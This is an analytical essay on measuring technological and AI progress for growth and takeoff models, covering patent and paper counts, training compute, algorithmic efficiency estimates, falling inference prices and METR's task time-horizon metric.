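Crop yields, transistor counts and total factor productivity (TFP) measure the effects of new ideas. Patents and scientific papers are closer to the ideas themselves, because each one describes something its authors present as new. The total number of patents ever granted also resembles A in the idea production function in that it can only rise, whereas TFP sometimes falls. But a patent count gives a new kind of engine the same weight as a slightly better bottle cap.

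### What a patent count records

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time. In return, the owner has to publish how the invention works. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) cites two warnings from the economist Zvi Griliches's 1990 survey of the use of patent statistics: firms keep some inventions as trade secrets, and patents differ greatly in quality and economic effect.

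Secrecy would matter less if every industry patented the same share of its inventions. Suppose that manufacturers take out two patents per invention and other firms take out one. In an economy with 100 inventions a year, 80 of them from manufacturers, the patent count is 180. If manufacturers later produce only 30 of the 100 inventions, the count falls 28 percent, to 130, even though inventors are just as productive. A shift of this size happened in the United States, where manufacturers' share of domestic patents fell from 78 percent in the late 1970s to 30 percent in the 2010s.

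Changes in the law affect every industry at once. US courts made software and business methods easier to patent in the 1990s, and the Supreme Court made many software patents harder to defend in 2014. Researchers can deal with such changes by comparing firms only with other firms in the same period, which removes anything common to all of them. But this also removes the common trend over time, which a growth model needs.

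### Weighting patents by importance

The most common correction weights each patent by how often later patents cite it. Fort and colleagues count only citations from the first five years after a patent is granted, so that older patents don't score higher just because they have had more time to be cited. They also exclude a firm's citations of its own patents, since these may reflect an attempt to block competitors.

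Leonid Kogan and co-authors (2017) instead weight a patent by how the owner's share price reacts to the grant. The result is in dollars, so a $20 million patent counts twice as much as a $10 million one. Fort and colleagues note that higher stock-market returns to patents are associated with faster growth later. However, the share price reflects the profit investors expect the owner to make, including profit from keeping competitors out. The method also works only for publicly traded companies, whose share of domestic patents fell from 63 to 55 percent over four decades.

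Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy (2021) compare the wording of patents. A patent scores highly if it resembles later patents more than earlier ones, which suggests that it was new and influential. Fort and colleagues call a patent a breakthrough if its score, adjusted for the average score in its year, is in the top 5 percent of all patents since 1836. The adjustment removes the effect of changes in writing style, but it also removes any real rise in the novelty of the average patent.

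Fort and colleagues tested how well these measures track productivity by comparing the growth of each firm's stock of patents, citations or breakthroughs with the growth of its sales per worker. The table shows how many percentage points more sales per worker grew over five years when the stock grew 10 points more.

| Measure | 1977–82 | 1982–87 | 1997–2002 | 2007–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents, unweighted | 1.2 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
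| Citations from other firms | 1.2 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Breakthrough patents | −0.2 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 2.7 |

The unweighted patent count tracks firms' sales growth about as well as citations do, and mostly better than breakthroughs do. The comparison is not quite fair to breakthroughs, because far fewer firms have any. It also covers growth in patents and sales over the same five years, so it does not show that a rise in patents predicts later sales growth.

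### More patents per dollar, less growth per dollar

Fort and colleagues linked Census Bureau records on all US private employers to patents from 1977 to 2021. Inflation-adjusted research spending roughly tripled, while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. Growth per research dollar therefore fell by about two thirds, which fits Bloom and colleagues' finding that ideas are getting harder to find. But patents per research dollar rose by about half.

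The result depends on which firms the data cover. Among publicly traded companies alone, patents per research dollar ended the period slightly below where they started. Fort and colleagues' choice of price index works against their finding, because adjusting spending for consumer prices instead of researchers' wages makes research input grow faster.

Fort and colleagues also estimated how a firm's patenting responds to changes in its own research spending. In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its accumulated research spending could expect about 20 percent more patents, and by the 2010s it could expect 39 percent more. Official research surveys over-represent large manufacturers, so Fort and colleagues repeated the analysis with three payroll-based measures of research input. The response was generally stable or rising.

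Growth nevertheless did not speed up. Fort and colleagues split the sales growth of patenting firms into parts associated with patents, employment and everything else. Patents accounted for 1 to 4 percentage points in every five-year period. "Everything else" contributed 8 points between 2002 and 2007, then −3 and −1 in the next two periods. One possible explanation is that ideas now spread less easily between firms, for instance because large companies have become better at shutting out rivals.

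### Objections to the patent evidence

Fort and colleagues concede that unpatented ideas might matter more for growth and might be getting harder to find. They argue that if patent quality had declined, the link between patents and growth would have weakened, and it did not.

That argument doesn't cover one kind of decline. Suppose lawyers everywhere start filing more patents on the same inventions, so every firm's patent stock grows 10 points faster over five years. The differences between firms stay the same, and so does the estimated link between patents and growth. But at the 2012–17 estimate of that link, the extra patents would lower the growth attributed to everything else by 3.7 points. Fort and colleagues found roughly this combination of a steady link and weak growth from other causes, so general patent inflation could explain part of their result.

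A deeper problem is that patents per dollar is an absolute amount, while the growth of sales per worker is a percentage. As with transistors, research productivity can rise when measured in absolute terms but fall when measured in percentage terms.

A rough β for patents makes them easier to compare with TFP. Suppose the stock of patents doubled while patents per research dollar rose 1.5-fold.

1. The growth rate of the stock per research dollar is then 1.5/2, or 0.75, of its starting value, a fall of a quarter.
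2. If λ is 1, new patents per dollar are proportional to A^(1−β), where A is the stock of patents.
3. So 2^(1−β) = 1.5, which gives a β of about 0.4.

On these assumptions, percentage growth in patents gets harder to achieve, with a β of 0.4, but far more slowly than percentage growth in TFP, for which Bloom and colleagues found a β of 3.1. Both values can describe the same history if TFP is proportional to the patent stock raised to the power 0.13. Doubling the patent stock would then raise TFP by about 10 percent.

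The essay *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas* argues that data on research spending and economic growth fit infinitely many combinations of the returns to extra researchers, the difficulty of finding ideas and the effect of ideas on output. Bloom and colleagues attribute the whole gap between research spending and growth to the difficulty of finding ideas. Patents give some evidence about how many ideas research produces, but only to the extent that they represent ideas.

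The optimistic result doesn't rest on patent counts alone. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) measured research output by TFP instead of patents and found that the returns to research in US manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. But returns to individual firms can differ from returns to the economy, because a firm can profit from research by taking customers from a rival.

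Growiec, McAdam and Mućk used US patent applications from 1968 to 2019 and counted research equipment as a separate input. They found that the productivity of research labour rose by about 1 percent a year and concluded that equipment had become scarce, not ideas. They estimated an elasticity of substitution between equipment and labour of 0.7 to 0.8, which means that neither can easily replace the other. If the elasticity is 0.75, both inputs start with equal weight, and doubling both doubles output, then even an unlimited number of researchers could raise patenting only eightfold with the same equipment. If AI research works in the same way, a very large number of automated researchers would soon run short of computers for their experiments.

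### AI patents and computing power

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) compares the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents with the growth of computing resources over about five decades. The yearly numbers of papers and patents doubled roughly every ten years, while computing resources doubled roughly every two.

They explain the gap with a standard production function, in which output depends on computing K and labour L:

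Y = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

In the equation, A is a constant that absorbs units and other influences, not the technology level. The exponents come from the US research industry, where about 80 percent of the value that firms add goes to employees. Computing doubles five times in ten years, a 32-fold increase. Raising 32 to the power 0.2 gives 2, which matches the observed doubling of papers and patents.

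This calculation leaves out growth in the workforce. If the number of researchers also doubled in those ten years, the formula would predict a 3.5-fold rise. Douglas and Verstyuk do include labour when they fit the full model. They find that papers and patents mostly exceed its predictions in earlier decades and usually fall short in the last one.

Since 2012, AI patents have grown much faster, doubling about every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest this is because AI's share of all computing has risen, which their measure of computing doesn't capture. They point to the chipmaker Nvidia, whose revenue rose from 3 percent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. Patents would also have grown faster if companies had become more eager to file them.

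The formula implies that if computers could also do the researchers' work, labour would grow as fast as computing, and output would double every two years instead of every ten. It cannot show whether progress would keep accelerating after that, because it has no term for existing knowledge. Omitting that term is equivalent to assuming that β is 1.

### Why patents miss frontier AI

Patents are a poor record of progress in the most advanced AI systems, although they cover a lot of software. Firms in the information sector, which includes software, telecommunications and data processing, produced 37 percent of breakthrough patents at the start of the 2010s, up from 7 percent in the late 1970s.

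Many improvements in AI are never patented. US law does not allow patents on abstract ideas or mathematical formulas, and many of these improvements are new ways of doing calculations. A patent also requires publication. A company that discovers a better way to train its models can use it in its own data centres, where competitors cannot see it. Even with a patent, it would struggle to find out whether a competitor was secretly using the same method, so keeping the method secret is often the better choice.

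Patent grants also lag behind the inventions they cover. On average, 2.6 years pass between application and grant, and one application in ten takes more than five years. If effective compute for AI training kept growing at its recent pace, it would rise 400-fold in 2.6 years. Data on applications are more current, but they include applications that the patent office will reject.

### Papers in the age of AI writing

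Papers are useful for measuring technological progress because researchers often publish them within weeks of finishing their work, and because they cover ideas that nobody can patent. Some forecasters also use the number of people publishing on a topic to measure research input. AI has made both uses less reliable because it reduces the work of writing a paper.

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives figures for arXiv, the main server where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers before peer review.

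| Month | Submissions | Average annual growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

The doubling time fell from about seven and a half years to two, which would mean that science had sped up dramatically if each paper were a unit of progress. Some of the increase may be real, since AI tools make parts of research faster and easier, as Boboris notes. But arXiv also reports more weak papers. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes "thin" papers with little content and "salami" papers, which split one piece of research into several and so raise the count without adding discoveries.

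The increase is also uneven. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while those in other categories roughly doubled. Paper counts are therefore most distorted in the field that matters most to forecasts of an AI-driven growth explosion.

Attempts to control the growth in submissions also change the count. The Decoder reported that in 2025 arXiv began to require peer review before it would accept review articles and position papers in computer science. Authors who submit unchecked AI output now risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month, including rejected papers. Avasthi (2026) objects that volunteer moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record. If most researchers reached the limit, the monthly count would simply be twice the number of submitters.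 That has not happened yet. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October.

Patents have some protection because applicants pay fees and examiners check each application. But AI can draft patent applications too, and any resulting surge in grants would appear only after the usual delay between application and grant. Textual measures of novelty are particularly at risk. If patent lawyers adopt AI writing tools, the first patents drafted this way may resemble later patents more than earlier ones simply because of their style, which could make them look like breakthroughs. Adjusting for each year's average score would remove only the part of this effect shared by all patents in that year.

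### Using counts in a takeoff model

200 patents represent twice as much technology as 100 only if the average patent is equally important in both groups. Weighting patents by their stock-market value gives clearer ratios than other weightings, but these ratios compare expected profits. A patent that earns its owner twice as much doesn't necessarily help later researchers twice as much.

Even with perfect weights, a forecaster would still need the conversion elasticity η, which links the technology measure back to research effort. In the example above, patents had a β of about 0.4. With λ = 1, that gives an r of about 2.4, far above the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply for TFP. A forecaster who overlooked the change of unit would predict an explosion from the patent data but not from TFP. With patents as the unit, growth would accelerate only if a 1 percent rise in the patent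 stock raised effective research effort by more than 0.4 percent. Fort and colleagues measure how spending leads to patents and how patents accompany sales growth, but neither relationship gives η. For AI, technological progress would raise research effort mainly through better AI systems, and developers keep secret much of what makes those systems better.

Patents are more useful as evidence that research effort matters at all. National TFP data often can't rule out a λ of zero. Fort and colleagues compare changes in spending at thousands of firms and find that higher spending goes with more patents. This doesn't prove causation, because a promising discovery could lead a firm both to spend more and to patent more. It also doesn't give λ for the whole economy, because if two firms race to patent the same invention, extra spending may help one win without producing an additional invention.

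## Computing power and algorithmic efficiency

Computation is easier to count than inventions because an arithmetic operation is the same on every computer and in every year, and nobody has to judge its importance. Forecasters of AI progress have based several units on this count, the last of which is effective compute.

### From operations per dollar to effective compute

A dollar buys more operations each year because chips improve. Robi Rahman of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that performance per dollar rises by around 30 percent a year, a factor of 1.3. Developers also spend more. Epoch AI (2026) puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 4.6-fold annual growth in training computation, the number of operations that go into creating a system. For a language model this number is roughly

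C = 6 · N · D

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training text. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^22 operations.

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, more slowly than the computation used in the largest training runs. If both trends continued, these runs would take an ever larger share of the world's AI chips, so training computation cannot keep growing at its present rate indefinitely.

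Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference year, so it includes improvements in method that a count of operations leaves out. A run of 10^22 operations with methods ten times as efficient as the reference counts as 10^23. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, stressed that hardware and algorithmic gains multiply and that neither is negligible over long periods.

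### From a halving time to a growth rate

Hernandez and Brown tracked how much computation developers needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, developers needed 44 times less, which *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports as a 97.7 percent reduction. On average, the computation needed halved about every 15 months. Erdil and Besiroglu later estimated a halving time of nine months for image classification, with an interval of 4 to 25 months.

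The best-known figure for language models comes from Anson Ho and co-authors (2024), who found that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. This halving time has to be converted to a rate for use in growth models.

1. A year contains 12/8.4, or 1.43, halving times.
2. Algorithmic efficiency therefore rises by a factor of 2^1.43, or 2.7, each year.
3. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is 0.99, which is the continuous growth rate.

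Logarithmic growth rates are convenient because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the growth factors. If training computation grows 4.1-fold a year, its logarithmic rate is 1.41. Adding 0.99 for algorithmic efficiency gives 2.40 for effective compute, or 11-fold a year, close to the tenfold rise that Davidson and Houlden call one "year of AI progress".

### Inferring efficiency from past models

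Ho and co-authors used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 to fit an equation that predicts how well a model handles unseen text from its number of parameters, its amount of training data and its date. Later models did better than their size and data alone would suggest, and the researchers used the equation to convert that improvement into saved computation. The 95 percent interval for the time it took the computation needed for a given performance to halve is 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to a reduction by a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 per year. A later calculation with more data widened the range for the annual factor to between 1.5 and 64.

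The equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, but some are better than others, and their skill may correlate with how much computing power they have. If so, the fit attributes some of the gains from better methods to computation, or the reverse. Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate could be up to nine times slower. A researcher who helped produce the original estimate called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's newsletter.

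Other researchers avoid the equation. They pick a narrow range of scores, find the models that reached it with the least computation at each date, and draw a line through them. This needs fewer assumptions, but often few models fall within the range. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating from that pair alone gives an annual improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold.

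Epoch AI's newsletter collects estimates of both kinds. Most central values lie between 3 and 20 times a year, and the intervals range from 1.1 to 300. The newsletter's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, including the training that developers add after a model has learned to predict text. A simple comparison supports the lower part of that range. The small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

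All of these estimates rely on models that developers happened to build. For example, nobody retrained GPT-3 with ten times the computation and 2020 methods, so researchers have to guess how such a model would have performed.

### Retraining old architectures

An experiment can replace some of that guesswork. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained old and new designs on the same text and compared how much computation each needed. They started with the LSTM, the usual design for language models before 2017, and ended with a modern version of the Transformer, the design that replaced it. They also removed individual improvements from the Transformer to measure how much each contributed.

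At small scale, most individual changes saved less than half of the computation. Together with the switch from LSTMs, they made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Adding published estimates for better data, better splitting of text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, raised the total gain to about 76-fold. Ho and co-authors had found a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023.

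Much of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues varied the size of the training runs. They measured loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, and subtracted 1.9 as the part that no model can remove. The remaining loss fell as a power of computation, with an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.089 for an early Transformer. The small difference has a large effect:

1. Ten times more computation divides the Transformer's remaining loss by 10^0.089, or 1.23.
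2. To achieve the same reduction, an LSTM needs 10^(0.089/0.067), or about 21 times more computation.
3. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows 2.1-fold with every tenfold rise in its computation, and nearly tenfold with every thousandfold rise.

The advantage of a second change, in how developers balanced model size against the amount of training text, also depended on scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use extra computation mostly for larger models. A developer with a hundred times more computation who followed this advice would make the model 29 times larger and use 3.5 times more text. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that both should grow about equally, which in this example means tenfold each. Following the earlier advice wasted little computation at the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had tested, but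 much more at larger ones.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical size for a notable model of 2023.

| Change | Gain in training efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold |
| From Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of size and text | 3.7-fold |
| Everything that works equally well at any scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

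A 3,360-fold increase over 11 years averages 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

The 2023 figure is extrapolated five powers of ten beyond the data, since the largest LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by a quarter in either direction, keeping the measured small-scale results fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, or 1.8- to 2.6-fold a year. They also warn that hardly anyone has studied how to scale LSTMs, and that better settings could shrink the gap. The small-scale result is more secure. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a similar experiment in which three widely used improvements gave a 165-million-parameter model a combined gain of about 3.5-fold.

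### Software gains that depend on hardware

A single number can describe algorithmic efficiency only if a new method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. Forecasters can then account for the method by multiplying computation by a fixed factor. If the savings vary with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on what the forecaster compares the method with.

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, all built in the same way. Compared with LSTMs of matching performance, their efficiency rises by 63 percent a year, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM widens as training runs grow. Compared with ordinary Transformers, their efficiency doesn't grow at all, since it stays twice as high throughout. The whole 63 percent comes from buying more computers rather than from new algorithms, but a forecaster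 who used LSTMs as the reference would record it as software progress.

This matters for a software intelligence explosion, in which hardware stays fixed. Tadepalli's estimates of efficiency growth include the 2.6-fold gain that does not depend on scale, which is only 9 percent a year over 11 years. That probably understates progress on fixed hardware. If the extrapolation is right, a developer who had owned 2023's computers in 2012 would still have gained 352-fold by switching to Transformers. With hardware fixed, that advantage would not have widened afterwards. Progress would have come in one huge jump and a few small ones, so the average of 2.1-fold a year would not have described any particular year well.

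Fixed hardware could also make such jumps harder to find. Josephson points to multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, and its value became clear only as models grew. Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few developers can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than researchers had a few years ago. Both could be right about the past, since computing power for experiments grew alongside algorithmic ideas. They disagree about what would happen if computing power stopped growing, which has not happened yet.

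DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, shows how much a developer can do with limited hardware. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. But Josephson notes that DeepSeek gained most from techniques that work best at large scale.

### Better data and distillation

Scale dependence may not explain all of the measured progress. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two models' designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that much of the difference comes from better training data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and artificial text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on it. Better data also explains more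 easily than scale why AI systems improved in the year before the newsletter appeared, when training computation did not grow much.

Direct comparisons of data sets give smaller numbers. In a large study that Gundlach and colleagues cite, most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, and the best new collection's creators claimed a factor of ten. These comparisons used general web text, so they may miss the gains from data written for a particular kind of task.

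Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, complicates the measurement of algorithmic efficiency. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the performance of BERT, an early language model, with 3 percent of the training computation. This is a 33-fold gain in efficiency only if the calculation omits the computation used to train BERT. Distillation also cannot extend the frontier of capability, as a 33-fold gain in effective compute would. A developer whose largest run used 10^25 operations can distil the result into a model that needs much less computation, but distilling again would not produce a model as capable as one trained with 33 × 10^25 operations.

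Some efficiency gains do not appear in a count of operations. FlashAttention, for example, reorganises how a chip moves data, so training takes less time and energy for the same number of operations. Techniques that make training more reliable reduce the resources wasted on failed runs.

### What falling prices measure

The estimates above all concern training efficiency. The efficiency of running a trained model, called inference efficiency, is harder to observe because companies rarely publish how many operations their models need to answer a question, though they do publish prices.

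*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates what it cost to run models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price per token available at the time. Counting tokens matters because newer models reason at length before answering. If the price per token falls tenfold but a model uses five times as many tokens, the cost of an answer only halves.

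They then fitted the equation

log(cost) = b₀ + b₁ · log(odds of a correct answer) + b₂ · time

The coefficient b₂ gives the change in cost at a fixed score. The analysis concentrated on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. It fell 4.7-fold a year on a software engineering benchmark, but with only 13 data points, the interval for that estimate includes the possibility of no improvement.

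To isolate the effect of better algorithms in their GPQA Diamond calculation, Gundlach and colleagues removed two other causes of falling prices. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters for free and run it, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the chips.

1. The cost falls 5.3-fold a year for all models and 4.6-fold for open-weight models. The ratio, 1.15, is the estimated effect of shrinking profit margins.
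2. Hardware costs fall by 30 percent a year, a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43.
3. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves 3.22 for algorithms, with a 90 percent interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

The second step treats Rahman's 30 percent rise in performance per dollar as a 30 percent fall in cost, which gives a factor of 1.43 instead of 1.3. With 1.3, the result would be 3.5, well within the interval. Other choices matter far more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model instead of only the best-value ones, the cost fell by a factor of just 1.2 a year, less than the improvement in hardware alone. They think many developers aim for other things, such as speed or skills that the benchmark does not test.

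The remainder labeled "algorithms" also includes better data, distillation and overtraining, in which a developer trains a small model for much longer than is efficient so that it will be cheap to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that developers can cut running costs about tenfold by spending 10 to 100 times more on training. Part of the 3.22 may therefore reflect larger training budgets rather than new ideas.

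The rate also depends strongly on the score. The cost fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold for those in the lowest. An earlier study by Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found declines of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. It compared prices per token, so it did not account for answers getting longer.

The most recent estimate, from Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers a longer period and tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Since 2023 this cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that it has fallen four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing and six times as fast as the cost of computing.

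Prices can fall much faster in individual cases. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for $0.0004 a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, calculates this as a roughly 725-fold decline. That is at least 80-fold a year, six times the average factor.

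Roodman's 13-fold figure includes the effects of hardware and profit margins. The science and mathematics tests in *The Price of Progress* imply that margins contributed a factor of between 1.15 and 2.5. If hardware contributed a further factor of 1.43, algorithms and data would account for the remaining 3.6- to 7.9-fold a year. The estimates in the next table are therefore closer together than they first appear, except for the part of the retraining result that does not depend on scale.

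| Estimate | Fixed performance | Also includes | Halving time | Annual factor | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy | | 15 months | 1.7 | 0.54 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classification | | 9 months | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Ho and co-authors, 2012–2023 | Language prediction | Better data; growing scale | 8.4 months | 2.7 | 0.99 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, retraining | Language prediction at 2023 scale | | 11 months | 2.1 | 0.74 |
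| The same, scale-independent part only | Language prediction | | 8 years | 1.09 | 0.09 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, prices | Science test | Better data; distillation; overtraining | 7 months | 3.2 | 1.17 |
| Roodman, prices | Five benchmarks | All of these, plus hardware and margins | 3 months | 13 | 2.6 |

Tadepalli takes a weighted average of four of these rates, giving half the weight to the price-based 1.17 and a sixth each to 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09. The result is 0.92, or 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5- to 7.5-fold. The weights are judgement calls, and because the four studies measure different things, the average cannot show which measure a takeoff model should use.

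### Running efficiency and the number of AI workers

For a model of automated research, running efficiency is the more natural unit, because it determines how many AI researchers a stock of chips can support. Chan and colleagues work out the number for OpenAI:

1. The company's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens a day.
2. On an AI research benchmark, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that ran for up to eight hours, roughly one working day for a person.
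3. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers.

The central estimate is 20 million, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for a tenfold error in either direction. Doubling running efficiency would double these numbers, so η is 1 for running efficiency. Its value for training efficiency is unknown.

Only the part of a fall in AI prices that comes from better software increases the number of AI workers a fixed stock of chips can run. When a company cuts its profit margin, its customers pay less, but its chips produce no more tokens. Cheaper hardware lets the company buy more chips, but a software intelligence explosion by definition involves no additional chips.

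The calculation also assumes that an expert-level AI researcher will cost no more to run than today's systems, which may not hold. *The Price of Progress* finds that although the cost of achieving a given score has fallen, the cost of running the top-scoring model has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models are larger and reason for longer. If an expert-level system needed ten times as many operations per working day, the estimate of 20 million researchers would fall to 2 million. Higher spending also accounts for some of the progress on benchmarks. Among the best value models, GPQA Diamond scores improved only about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant.

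Running more copies of a system also differs from improving it. The standard idea production function adds up research effort, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Cheaper copies speed up only the tasks that a system can already do.

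His model puts a limit on the benefit. Suppose AI can perform a share α of research tasks and a fixed human staff does the rest. Even with unlimited copies, research output can rise by at most a factor of

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, unlimited copies raise output 5.9-fold if AI can do half of the tasks and about 370-fold if it can do 90 percent. In the first case, a company that already had millions of AI workers would gain almost nothing from doubling their number, however quickly running efficiency improved. Nobody has measured σ for AI research. Over the range that Tadepalli considers, 0 to 0.83, the limit with half of the tasks automated varies from 2-fold to 59-fold.

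## Task length, benchmark scores and years of progress

Algorithmic efficiency measures the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so it misses progress that lets an AI system do something no earlier system could do with any amount of compute. Forecasters therefore also use measures of capability. The most prominent is METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks an AI system can complete, in hours of skilled human work.

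### How METR builds the time horizon

METR starts with a collection of software tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the answer. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure:

1. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two. For 29 percent of the tasks it has no valid measurement and uses an expert's figure instead.
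2. Each AI system attempts the tasks, usually several times each, and the program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. The time the system takes does not count.
3. For each system, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time.
4. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

If p is the chance of success and t is the human time, the curve is

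ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

A more capable system has a higher a, and b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At p = 50 percent the left-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b).

Suppose a system has a = 3.6 and b = 0.6, with time in minutes. Its horizon is 2^6, or 64 minutes. It completes 86 percent of 8-minute tasks and 14 percent of tasks that take people eight and a half hours. A horizon of about an hour therefore doesn't mean the system can reliably do hour-long work. If the threshold were 80 percent instead of 50, the horizon would be only 13 minutes.

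If b is the same for every system, the 80 percent horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50 percent horizon, so the choice of threshold affects the level of the series but not its growth rate. METR originally let b differ between systems, but Nguyen and Fithian confirm an earlier METR finding that a shared value generally predicts success better.

### The 2026 estimates

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 systems. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

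| Systems released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Annual growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row uses the old estimates for systems from before 2023. In the other rows, growth looks faster with the new tasks mainly because estimates for older systems fell and those for newer ones rose. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

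In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public systems reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

### Measurement near the top of the scale

Researchers can locate the 50 percent point only if they have tasks that the system often fails. If it succeeds at nearly all of them, they can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

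Adding longer tasks is expensive. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. Of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. Statistical choices also matter more for systems with the longest horizons. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, the horizons of recent systems fell by up to 20 percent, while those of older systems changed less.

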